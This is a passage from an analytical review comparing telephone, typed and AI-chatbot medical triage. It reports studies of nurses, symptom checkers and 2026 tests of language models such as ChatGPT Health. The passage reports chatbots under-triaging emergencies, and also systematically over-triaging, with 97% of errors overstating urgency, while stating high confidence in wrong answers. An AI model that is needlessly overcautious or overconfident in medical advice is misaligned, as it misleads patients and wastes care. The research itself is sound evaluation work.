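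An adviser can replace some of these signs with questions, such as "Can you say a whole sentence without stopping for breath?" If the patient tries it and reports honestly, the answer recovers part of what a nurse would have heard. Slurred speech and confusion are harder to detect this way, because patients may not notice them and may still type normally with the help of spelling correction.

In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the better tool chose too low an urgency level for 26% of patients with acute neurological complaints, twice its rate for all patients. The lack of sight and voice may have contributed, since a stroke often shows in the face and speech. But the tool worked from hospital records, not messages typed by patients, and it also lacked vital signs, so the figure does not measure how much hearing a patient's voice would help.

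Telephone triage staff do not always hear the patient's voice, either. About a quarter of calls to the Copenhagen helpline concern children under 12, and the nurse normally talks to a parent. Gren and colleagues also cite a Swedish finding that in nearly half of the complaints about calls to emergency medical services, the call-handler had not spoken to the patient. For these calls, switching to text would lose the caller's tone of voice and any background sounds, but not the patient's speech.

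Typing also has advantages. A patient has time to reread the question, find a medicine packet or ask a relative when the pain began. The answer stays on the record in the patient's own words, so no nurse can enter it wrongly, as happened with rheumatic fever in the New Zealand test calls.

Some people may also find it easier to type about an embarrassing problem. Members of the public who advised Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues on *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (2019) raised this possibility. Patients can often attach photographs too, which would help with a rash or a swollen ankle, though an adviser who receives them is no longer working from text alone.

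These gains do not help people who cannot type. Someone who is struggling to breathe, has lost the use of a hand or cannot read the language may still be able to phone, or at least make a sound that worries the person who answers. Studies of typed triage usually leave such people out, so their results describe patients for whom typing works at least moderately well.

### Omaolo and the Finnish nurses

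The best test of typed triage has patients enter their own symptoms, but none of the triage results in the review by Wallace and colleagues came from such a test. Half of its ten studies involved real patients, but of the six that measured triage accuracy, four used written vignettes and two used emergency department records that researchers entered into the programs afterwards. A doctor or nurse had already put the patient's story into tidy medical language.

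In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024) tested Omaolo, a Finnish national service that uses fixed questionnaires and no AI, at 18 health centres between 2018 and 2020. On arrival, 877 adults with one of 15 common problems, such as a cough, back pain or a sore ear, typed their own answers to its questions, alone in a quiet room. A triage nurse then assessed each patient without knowing Omaolo's result.

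Omaolo chose the same urgency level as the nurse for 53.7% of patients, a higher one for 29% and a lower one for 17%. The researchers still classed 97.6% of its recommendations as safe, because they generally accepted those that were one level too low. That left 21 patients whom the nurse had judged urgent and Omaolo had not. A group of nine experts reviewed these cases and found no sign that anyone had been in danger, but five of the nine worked on developing or producing Omaolo.

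The 97.6% also has the same weakness as the 97% average for telephone triage, because few of the patients had serious acute symptoms.

Liu and colleagues report three figures for Omaolo that cannot all come from the same table of results. The first is a sensitivity of 62.6%, which would mean that the tool missed more than a third of the patients whom nurses considered urgent. The others are a specificity of 69.2% and a correlation of only 0.089 between the tool's decisions and the nurses', on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

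A simple check shows the contradiction. The researchers report a positive predictive value (the share of patients marked urgent whom the nurse also judged urgent) of 49.4% and a negative predictive value of 59.5%. In any two-by-two table, the square of the correlation equals (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1). The published percentages give 0.318 × 0.089, or about 0.028, so the correlation should be about 0.17. If the sensitivity and specificity are right and are based on the 344 patients the researchers describe as urgent, it should be about 0.31.

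Omaolo was therefore either moderately useful for separating urgent patients from others or hardly better than chance, depending on which figures are correct. The exact-match rate of 53.7% is easier to trust because the counts of equal, higher and lower recommendations add up to 877.

That 54% match is close to the 49% to 53% agreement between two nurses who interviewed the same emergency department patients in person. This does not prove that typing loses nothing, because the Finnish patients had a short list of mostly minor problems, which probably concentrated them in fewer urgency levels and made a match by chance more likely. Still, the comparison shows that a 54% match is not, by itself, evidence that half of the typed advice was wrong.

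After making their own decisions, the nurses could read Omaolo's report and change their minds. They did so for 19 patients, each time moving closer to Omaolo's recommendation. They often explained that the patient had described different symptoms to them than in the questionnaire. For these few patients, the typed questionnaire had apparently collected relevant facts that the face-to-face conversation missed.

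### When the judges see only the typed answers

A much larger Swiss study reported better results, but its design could not detect most of the accuracy lost through typing. *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, 2024) tested a program called SMASS pathfinder with 2,543 adults who came to a hospital in Baden. Meer is the founder and chief executive of the company that makes the program, and another author worked there part-time. An independent statistician analysed the data, and no company employee helped run the trial.

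Patients answered the program's questions on a tablet. For each patient, one doctor from a first panel read the report of the answers and chose a range of acceptable urgency levels. The program's recommendation fell below that range for 210 patients (8.3%) and above it for 450 (17.7%). Two doctors on a second panel reviewed the 210 and agreed that the advice had been too mild for 50 of them. A third panel of five doctors then judged whether those 50 patients had been at risk.

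The third panel did not unanimously judge that any patient had probably been in danger, but a majority thought so for four patients, or 0.16% of the total. The upper end of the confidence interval was below 1%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so they concluded that the program was safe.

But the first two panels had only the typed answers. If a patient with a serious infection described only mild symptoms, the program would recommend waiting, the first doctor would read the same answers and agree, and nobody would review the case again. Only the third panel also saw hospital discharge notes, and only for the 50 patients whose cases reached it. Nobody used the notes to look for danger among the other 2,493.

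Meer chose this design because medical triage in primary care usually has to rely on symptoms, and a doctor who had examined the patient would have known more than the program did. The choice is reasonable for testing whether the program uses its information well, but it means the study measures adviser error and leaves out most of the channel loss.

A German study that Meer cites judged Ada, a symptom-assessment app, against nurses who triaged 378 walk-in patients using the Manchester Triage System. The table compares the three tools.

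| Tool | Patients | Who judged the urgency | Tool less urgent than the judge | Tool more urgent than the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaolo | 877 | Nurse with the patient | 17% | 29% |
| Ada | 378 | Nurse with the patient | 9% | 57% |
| SMASS pathfinder | 2,543 | Doctor reading the typed answers | 8% | 18% |

The judges disagreed with SMASS pathfinder least often, as expected when tool and judge have the same information. The German researchers found a potentially hazardous situation for 20 patients (5.3%), compared with at most four (0.16%) in Baden. Some of that gap must come from other differences. The Swiss doctors could accept a range of levels, and three panels in turn had to fail a patient's triage before the patient counted as at risk. The programs also differed, so subtracting one result from the other does not measure what is lost by typing.

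The Baden patients also made for a lenient test. They had already decided to come to a hospital, the program told 68% of them to seek care immediately, and the study excluded those who needed immediate life-saving treatment. A person at home who is unsure whether to seek help is more likely to receive mild advice and has no nurse nearby if that advice is wrong.

Meer's panels judged thousands of patients from text alone, but nobody telephoned the same patients and judged them on the same scale. Liu and colleagues compared software with nurses. Neither study therefore measures how much accuracy a clinician would lose by changing from the telephone to typed messages.

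### NHS 111 online against the telephone service

NHS 111 seems well suited to comparing online and telephone triage, because its website and telephone line use the same algorithm and so would ask the same questions. But on the telephone, a health advisor also explains questions and interprets vague answers, so any difference in accuracy would include the effect of the advisor's help.

Evidence on this was scarce when the online service began. To inform the service's development, Chambers and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2018 and found 27 studies of online symptom checkers and similar services. They judged the evidence on patient safety weak. The programs tended to be more cautious than health professionals, and there was very little evidence on whether patients followed the advice.

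One report in the review compared an online service with telephone data from NHS 111. It came from Babylon Health, whose app was on trial in London, and it had no control group. NHS England had also run pilots in four regions in 2017, but had not published its full evaluation when Chambers and colleagues wrote their review. They concluded that England had introduced the service amid uncertainty about its likely effects.

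Comparing the dispositions or hospital admissions of online users with those of callers would not show whether typing makes assessments worse. The review found that younger and better-educated people were more likely to use online services. They would probably have fewer serious illnesses than callers, and might describe them more clearly. These differences could lead to fewer deaths among online users even if typing made each assessment worse.

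### Too few typed facts

A short message can also omit details that the patient would gladly have included. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested whether AI models detect such omissions. One specialised decision model and four language models chose among four actions, including emergency referral, non-urgent care and asking for clarification, based on typed descriptions of patients. The reference standard for emergency referral was the majority opinion of physicians, not what later happened to the patients, so the test cannot show how many emergencies the descriptions failed to reveal.

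The models chose the reference action at 49% to 60% of the 135 decision points. Always choosing non-urgent care would have scored 36%. According to the published percentages, asking for clarification was the right action at 37 points. The best model, GPT Sol, asked at 10 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked at none. A text channel could have carried the missing facts at all 37 points if the models had asked.

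## How much error comes from the person or the protocol rather than the telephone?

When advisers all work by telephone, the telephone cannot explain differences in their accuracy. Suppose one adviser recognises 80% of urgent callers, and another, with similar callers and the same amount of over-triage, recognises 70%. At least 10 percentage points of the second adviser's misses are then adviser error, and probably more, because the better adviser makes mistakes too. In practice, such differences are often at least as large as the 5 to 10 percentage points by which the telephone itself seems to reduce accuracy.

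### Identical cases, different advice

Nurses given the same case don't always recommend the same care. In *An audit of paediatric fever in NHS Direct*, Lambell, Cooper and colleagues (2003) gave three scenarios about feverish children to 100 nurses at NHS Direct, the English helpline that preceded NHS 111. For one child, 80% recommended self-care. For another, 51% recommended a routine GP appointment, and for the third, 88% recommended urgent care.

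If each child had one correct disposition, at least 20%, 49% and 12% of the nurses chose the wrong one for the first, second and third child, whatever the correct answers were. Two neighbouring levels of care may both have been acceptable for the second child, but the telephone cannot explain why the nurses disagreed.

*NHS Direct*, a study of the helpline's consistency, used 119 scenarios based on low-priority ambulance calls to compare nurses at four call centres with different software. Agreement (kappa) was 0.375, almost the same as between the two groups of Swiss doctors who judged the same walk-in patients.

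Nurses varied just as clearly with real callers. In *Do different types of nurses give different triage decisions in NHS Direct?*, O'Cathain, Nicholl and colleagues analysed 60,794 calls taken by 296 nurses. Overall, the nurses advised self-care in 40% of calls, but the tenth of nurses who advised it least did so in 22% or fewer. If the nurses had taken equal numbers of similar calls and differed only by chance, that 22% would have been about 36%. Some nurses may have worked shifts with sicker callers, but many were probably more cautious than their colleagues.

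### Better judgement or more caution?

Graversen and colleagues had physicians rate 1,294 recorded Danish calls, and the ratings show both types of error for three groups of advisers. "Clinically relevant" errors exclude the mildest grade, in which the call's urgency should have been only slightly higher or lower.

| | GPs | Nurses with software | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant under-triage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
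| Clinically relevant over-triage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Under-triage of any degree | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Over-triage of any degree | 11% | 23% | 20% |
| Right level (calculated) | 71% | 67% | 62% |

Nurses made half as many clinically relevant under-triage errors as GPs, but about twice as many over-triage errors. When errors of any degree are counted, nurses under-triaged seven or eight fewer callers per 100 than GPs and over-triaged 12 more. They placed slightly fewer callers at the right level. A more cautious threshold among nurses would produce this pattern even if their judgement were no different from that of GPs.

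However, the nurses asked better questions. Raters found that nurses failed to ask the essential questions in 28% of their calls, compared with 36% for GPs and 44% for other physicians. In calls where medical history and medication mattered, they judged the questions about them poor in 40%, 50% and 59% of cases, respectively. Better information should reduce both types of error, but the nurses made fewer errors of only one type.

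The software may explain both the fuller questioning and the caution, since developers design such programs mainly to avoid under-triage. The nurses also worked for a different service and were paid by the hour, while the GPs were paid per service. The nurses could pass a difficult caller to a doctor, and the raters could count that as the right decision. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

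GPs and the other physicians are easier to compare, because a different threshold cannot explain the gap between them. Both groups under-triaged 17.8% of callers to some degree, but the other physicians over-triaged nearly twice as many as the GPs did. If the other physicians had had equally good judgement and were only more cautious, they would have under-triaged fewer callers than the GPs. They therefore seem to have been less accurate over the same channel, perhaps because GPs have more experience of such patients. Part of the gap may be due to bias, since 16 of the 24 raters were GPs and raters tended to favour their own profession. Adjusting for this narrowed the difference between the two groups on most ratings.

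In their later analysis of calls about abdominal pain, Graversen and colleagues again found that nurses under-triaged about half as often as GPs and over-triaged almost four times as often. Physicians judged that advisers had under-triaged 13.2% of these callers at night, compared with 6.4% during the day and evening. A telephone carries the same information at any hour, so it doesn't explain this difference. Staff might be tired at night, or stricter because few appointments are available, but people who ring at night may also be more ill. This difference did not appear in the randomly chosen calls, so it needs confirmation.

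### How a wrong method can give the right answer

Derkx and colleagues designed their simulated calls to detect advisers who reached the right disposition by luck. Actors presented each of seven cases three times to each of 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, making 357 calls. For each case, a panel of GPs had agreed on nine to 15 questions that staff had to ask. Staff asked an average of 21% of them. They chose the right disposition in 58% of calls and one that was not urgent enough in 41%.

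Even the 58% is barely better than giving every caller the same advice. Four of the seven cases needed only self-care, so telling every caller to stay at home would have been right 57% of the time.

Six of the cases formed the pairs mentioned earlier. The two callers in each pair differed in only one answer, which determined whether the patient could stay at home or needed to see a doctor that evening.

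| Complaint | Deciding fact, given only if staff asked | Right disposition without the fact | Right disposition with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of antimalarial drugs | 94% | 22% |
| Vomiting child | A head injury that afternoon | 96% | 2% |

A nosebleed with new bruises can be a sign of a dangerous bleeding disorder. A call handler who never asks about bruises will give the same advice to a caller who has them and a caller who doesn't, so one of them will get the wrong advice. A study that included only the milder case would report 96% accuracy, and nobody would notice that the handler had no basis for the decision.

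Some correct decisions were also lucky. By the researchers' count, staff invited only 17 of the 153 callers who needed to be seen that evening (the percentages for the separate cases imply about 13). The researchers could find no clinical reason for seven of those 17 invitations.

None of these misses was channel loss, because the callers knew the deciding facts and would have given them if asked.

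Asking the right question did not always lead to the right advice. One call handler learned about the bruises, suspected a problem with the patient's blood and still advised seeing a doctor the following week. GPs rang back six of the callers who had mentioned the antimalarial drug, and told four of them to care for themselves. Staff at one centre asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but chose the right disposition in only 52% of calls. With 21 calls per centre, that result could be due to chance, and the staff may still have missed the most important questions.

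The 41% comes from simulated calls, so it is not an estimate of how often these centres under-triaged real patients. The researchers also left out emergencies that needed immediate care. The calls were made before 2011, when Dutch services adopted the Netherlands Triage Standard, the program that now prompts nurses with questions.

### When nurses overrule the software

Prompting the nurse with a program has not made triage reliable. For three complaints, Dutch researchers listened to recorded calls, obtained the later diagnoses from the patients' own GPs, and calculated how accurate the program's recommendations were before and after nurses and their supervising GPs changed them.

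In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) studied callers with symptoms of a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, in which stroke symptoms soon pass. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* covers breathless callers and also gives the results for chest discomfort. High urgency generally meant care within an hour, but Erkelens and colleagues accepted three hours for a transient ischaemic attack or minor stroke.

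| Complaint | Callers | Had a serious illness | Program's sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity and specificity after overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest discomfort | 2,023 | 14% | 73% and 43% | 86% and 34% |
| Suspected stroke | 1,269 | 55% | 72% and 48% | 86% and 40% |
| Shortness of breath | 1,833 | 17% | 56% and 61% | 54% and 65% |

For chest discomfort and suspected stroke, nurses who overruled the program cut the share of seriously ill callers given too low an urgency from more than a quarter to 14%. They changed 43% of the program's recommendations for suspected stroke, raising the urgency in two-thirds of those cases, but only 13% for chest discomfort, where they also mostly raised it.

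Some of this gain came from caution, because specificity fell by 8 or 9 points. A simple model can suggest how much. It assumes that callers' apparent urgency follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for the seriously ill and one for everyone else, and that the adviser marks everyone above a cut-off as urgent. In this model, lowering the program's cut-off until its specificity matched the nurses' would have raised its sensitivity to about 80% for chest discomfort and 78% for suspected stroke. The nurses reached 86% for both, so by this rough estimate about half of the gain came from caution and half from better judgement. The update to NHS Pathways in Yorkshire, by contrast, seems to have raised sensitivity mostly through caution.

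The program's own figures already include some of the nurses' judgement, because nurses choose the main complaint and enter the answers. *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system*, which draws on interviews with 24 Dutch triage nurses, reports that they sometimes adjust their entries until the recommendation matches their own view. Nurses also consulted a GP in about 59% of the calls about suspected stroke.

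The interviews also suggest that nurses' better judgement may depend partly on the caller's voice. Nurses described listening for tone and shortness of breath, and forming a mental picture of the patient. A text-only adviser could not match the part of their judgement that depends on hearing the caller.

However, overruling did not raise sensitivity at all for breathless callers, who should have benefited most if the voice were the main source of the gain. This evidence is not decisive, because the study left out callers with obviously severe breathing problems, who should have received an ambulance before the nurse reached the questions on shortness of breath. Another explanation, suggested by the researchers, is that nurses raise the urgency of chest pain more readily because they are especially afraid of missing a heart attack.

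Staff can also ignore triage software for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Implementing telephone triage in general practice* reports that some experienced nurses in the ESTEEM trial did not use the software or disregarded its suggestions because they thought it unsuitable for daytime general practice.

### Changing the questions

If the program's questions were the problem, a better set should separate ill callers from well ones more accurately. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) compared the Dutch program with two short chest-pain scores in the same 280 callers. Its measure was the C-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen ill caller has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For death or another major event within six weeks, the C-statistic was 0.62 for the program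 and 0.67 and 0.64 for the two short scores, with wide and overlapping confidence intervals.

These results could mean that callers' descriptions of chest pain contain too little information, whoever asks the questions. That would be channel loss, since an adviser in the same room could record the heart's electrical activity. But Manten and colleagues note that a newer set of questions had a C-statistic of 0.77 to 0.79 for heart attacks and unstable angina in the study that developed it. Such question sets often perform worse on new patients, so it is uncertain how much better questions would help.

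The developers of the Dutch program added parts of that newer set in October 2024. When Manten and colleagues applied the revised rules to their 280 callers, sensitivity for major events fell from 97% to 39% and specificity rose from 20% to 67%. The fall is probably exaggerated because staff had never asked some of the new questions, and the researchers treated missing answers as "no". Only 36 callers had a major event, and staff had completed the extra questions for just 22% of eligible callers. Even so, changing the protocol can clearly change how many emergencies are missed when the medium stays the same.

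### Why some urgent calls sound mild

A protocol depends on what the caller says and how the adviser interprets it. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, looked for failures of this kind in calls to Copenhagen's helpline. Among 937,056 calls in 2014, they found 327 cases in which a person received neither a visit nor a hospital appointment, then rang the emergency number within two hours and went into hospital by ambulance.

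That is about 0.04%, roughly a hundredth of the under-triage rate that physicians later found for nurses at the same helpline. Much of the gap exists because the definition excludes anyone who waited longer, reached hospital through a GP or died without making a second call.

The researchers then analysed 31 recorded calls about 19 patients. Many of the patients did not describe their illness in textbook terms. An elderly woman rang with severe abdominal pain, which she compared to her earlier kidney stones. The call handler could hear that her breathing was affected, but suggested she probably had a stomach infection and should take paracetamol and rest. When the woman later rang for an ambulance, the service triaged her as having chest pain.

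In that case, a warning sign came through on the call, but the call handler had settled on a harmless explanation and did not look for evidence against it. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues call this a fixation error.

Callers can encourage this mistake by playing down their symptoms. A middle-aged man with severe abdominal pain said he might just be constipated or have eaten too much, and a hospital later admitted him with a gallstone. Other call handlers discouraged callers from giving more information. One warned a caller that they would not be believed if they reported a temperature of 40°C in ten minutes' time.

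Twenty-one of the 31 calls met the researchers' standard for good communication, so rudeness was not the main problem. A friendly, well-organised conversation can still start from the wrong explanation. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show whether these features were more common in under-triaged calls than in others.

In a small Dutch study, *Missed Acute Coronary Syndrome During Telephone Triage at Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (2022), Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues compared 15 callers whose heart attack or unstable angina the service had missed with 120 other callers with chest discomfort, matched by age and sex. Pain somewhere other than behind the breastbone was much more common among the missed patients (63% against 25%). Nurses had consulted a GP in 87% of the missed cases, compared with 49% of the others. The nurses apparently often sensed something was unusual,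 but consulting a GP did not prevent the mistake in these cases.

Such descriptions are common enough to matter. *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* covers 5,418 Danish calls about people having heart attacks. In 24% of them, the main recorded symptom was something other than chest pain. The patients in those calls were older, with a median age of 73.5 compared with 67.5 in the other calls.

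Fifteen experts later listened to the 135 Dutch recordings without knowing which patients the service had missed. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) report in *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients* that the experts rated triage as unsafe for 73% of the missed cases and 22.5% of the others. If the telephone had completely hidden the danger, the experts should have rated the two groups as equally safe. Something in the recordings of missed cases, whether a symptom or an unasked question, usually gave the experts reason to worry.

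The experts themselves recognised the heart problems with a sensitivity of 86% but a specificity of only 51%, so they would also have raised many false alarms. They agreed little about safety, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This low agreement is also a reason for caution about the Danish ratings, because only one physician judged each of those calls.

### Which faults could a text-only AI adviser avoid?

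A text-only AI adviser could avoid most of the mistakes that come from haste. Unlike human advisers, it can work through a full list of questions at any hour, without having to finish in three minutes because other callers are waiting. *Thriving at work as a mediator*, a study of Swedish telephone nurses, cites interviews that describe stress, fatigue and understaffing as contributing to malpractice claims.

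This advantage depends on how developers build the adviser. A language model can skip an important question as easily as the Dutch call handlers did, and in the test of clarifying questions described earlier, even the best model usually failed to ask when it should have. Developers could require the model to ask a fixed list of questions before it gives a disposition, but the list would have to include the deciding ones. The model would also still have to classify a nosebleed with new bruises as urgent.

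Taking an unusual description at face value is harder to prevent. Suppose someone having a heart attack types, "Bad stomach ache, probably something I ate." A model that accepts this explanation will ask about food, vomiting and diarrhoea, and truthful answers may seem reassuring. A nurse on the telephone might make the same mistake, but could hear laboured breathing. The model should treat the patient's explanation as a guess and ask about breathlessness, sweating and pain in the chest or arm before advising rest at home.

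## How do AI advisers score, and what do the scores measure?

AI advisers under-triaged 52% of emergencies in one 2026 test and 5.5% in another. The tests used different models, cases and instructions, and the cases and instructions can change a score as much as the model can. Most tests give the model one finished message and score its first reply, so they measure how well it judges the facts it receives, but not whether it would have obtained those facts from a patient.

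### Two patients behind the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health-advice service inside its ChatGPT chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs, laboratory results and a physical examination. The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as a lack of transport made care hard to reach. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, and 960 answers in all.

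Three physicians on the team chose the right disposition for each vignette on a four-level scale. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes. The table covers the other half, which had a single right answer.

| Right disposition | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not applicable | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
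| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not applicable |

The 64 answers in the bottom row come from four vignettes about only two patients, each described with and without measurements. One was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32.

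The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the other 64 answers would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The rate depends on which emergencies the researchers choose, as it does when simulated patients telephone a human service.

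The asthma answers still show a weakness. In some, ChatGPT Health mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Some of Copenhagen's call handlers made a similar mistake when they heard a warning sign and kept to a harmless explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will develop. That is plausible, but two patients are too few to establish it.

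Measurements raised accuracy on these vignettes from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the gain came from patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health over-triaged these patients in 95% of answers without measurements and 34% with measurements. Some of the over-triage without measurements was reasonable, because the physicians did not change the right answer when they removed the measurements. A patient with a sore throat and a negative strep test can stay at home, but suggesting an appointment is defensible without the test. Measurements did not help in the two emergencies, which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56% of the time with measurements and 47% without.

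Reassurance from family or friends had a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. In the borderline vignettes, the recommendation shifted in 13% of answers with the reassurance and 3% without it. But only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifts after reassurance stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear vignettes where the patient needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly less common with the reassurance.

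The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since replaced with several newer ones. OpenAI told the medical news site Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model and that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service.

### The same vignettes in four formats

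The test prompt differed from an ordinary conversation because it told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much these instructions matter.

They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a message a patient might type, keeping the facts the same, and a physician checked the rewrites. The last column of the table covers the four vignettes that the 52% is based on.

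| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the emergencies varied threefold.

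Much of the variation arises when free-text answers are converted into one of the four lettered triage levels. Two language models judged each answer by its main recommendation and ignored advice about what to do if things changed. For the diabetic patient without measurements, a typical answer advised checking glucose and ketones now, seeing someone today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no level between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges often chose the less urgent level, and the answer counted as a missed emergency. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage of these four vignettes was assigned to that level. When the same message ended with a request for one letter, the models giving the advice chose the emergency department for this patient in all 12 runs.

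Chatbots often reply this way. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text replies to patients' messages made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that scores only the first reply doesn't measure what the model would have advised once the patient answered.

The 50% may also reflect a real risk as well as the effect of scoring, because conditional advice leaves part of the triage to the patient. The advice is safe for someone who owns a ketone meter, or who notices that not owning one means going to hospital. Someone who remembers only "today" might book an evening appointment. Neither letter describes both patients, and the experiment included no patients, so it could not show which case is more common.

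In every format, the models usually did not send the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department. They sent him there in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, in 1 of 6 with the original wording and a free-text answer, and in none of 12 when they answered the patient's message in free text. Doctors disagree about whether that was a mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. But the physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Since 28 of the original 33 under-triaged answers concern this patient, the 52% under-triage rate depends heavily on which judgment of his case is correct.

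Asking for a letter can make a model look safer or less safe. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0 and 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

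In the replication, the models' free-text accuracy fell from 84.7% on vignettes with measurements to 72.6% on those with only symptoms and history. According to the published counts, under-triage rose from about 5% to 14% of judgements, while over-triage rose only from about 11% to 13%. The 12-point drop in accuracy doesn't estimate what patients lose by typing instead of telephoning, because the measurements included laboratory results, which a telephone nurse wouldn't have either, and the right answers again stayed the same without the measurements.

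Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT Health. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a change in score could come from different advice or from different scoring of similar advice. A single physician checked the rewrites, and the models could not continue the conversation. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as the judges.

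The six models were also tested on just one variant of each vignette. In that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged only one of the four emergencies. It sent the asthma patient whose vignette gave no measurements to the emergency department there, but in none of the other 15 variants. The six models' 17% therefore doesn't prove that they are three times as safe as ChatGPT Health.

### Do newer models do better?

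Some newer models have missed far fewer urgent cases, though on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on respiratory problems. Each gave 50 answers about high-risk cases, of which they under-triaged 4 (8%), 8 (16%) and 11 (22%) respectively. Over-triage was between 5% and 7% across all answers. With only 50 high-risk answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of under-triage could be from about 3% to 19%. The difference between its 8% and ChatGPT Health's 52% could come from the model, the cases or the format.

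Giving older and newer models the same cases is a fairer way to measure progress. An early example is *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, in which physicians judged advice for 37 emergency department patients. They rated ChatGPT 3.5's triage as unsafe for 15 patients and ChatGPT 4.0's as unsafe for 8.

More recent comparisons are less encouraging. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes about psychiatric problems and a four-level scale. It included an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer model recognised more emergencies in two families (Claude Sonnet and Grok), the same number in one (GPT-5) and fewer in one (Gemini Pro). These changes ranged from a 4-point loss to a 7-point gain. Overall accuracy rose by 25 points for Gemini Pro and fell by 5 for Claude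 Sonnet, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), a low rate partly because they were cautious. Of all their errors, 97% overstated the urgency, and they chose the right level for only 20% of patients who needed an assessment within a week. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 answers that missed an emergency, so it gave no warning of those mistakes.

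None of these tests included the strongest models available in December 2026. The test scores describe particular products at particular dates, but the effects of case choice and answer format will probably last longer because they come from the design of the tests.

### Comparisons with physicians and nurses

It is hard to tell whether an AI's mistakes are unusual without human scores on the same cases. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected such scores from ten physicians for *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). They drew cases from online health questions, cancer patient summaries written by GPT-4, and medical test questions. For each case, physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians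 counted as the right answer.

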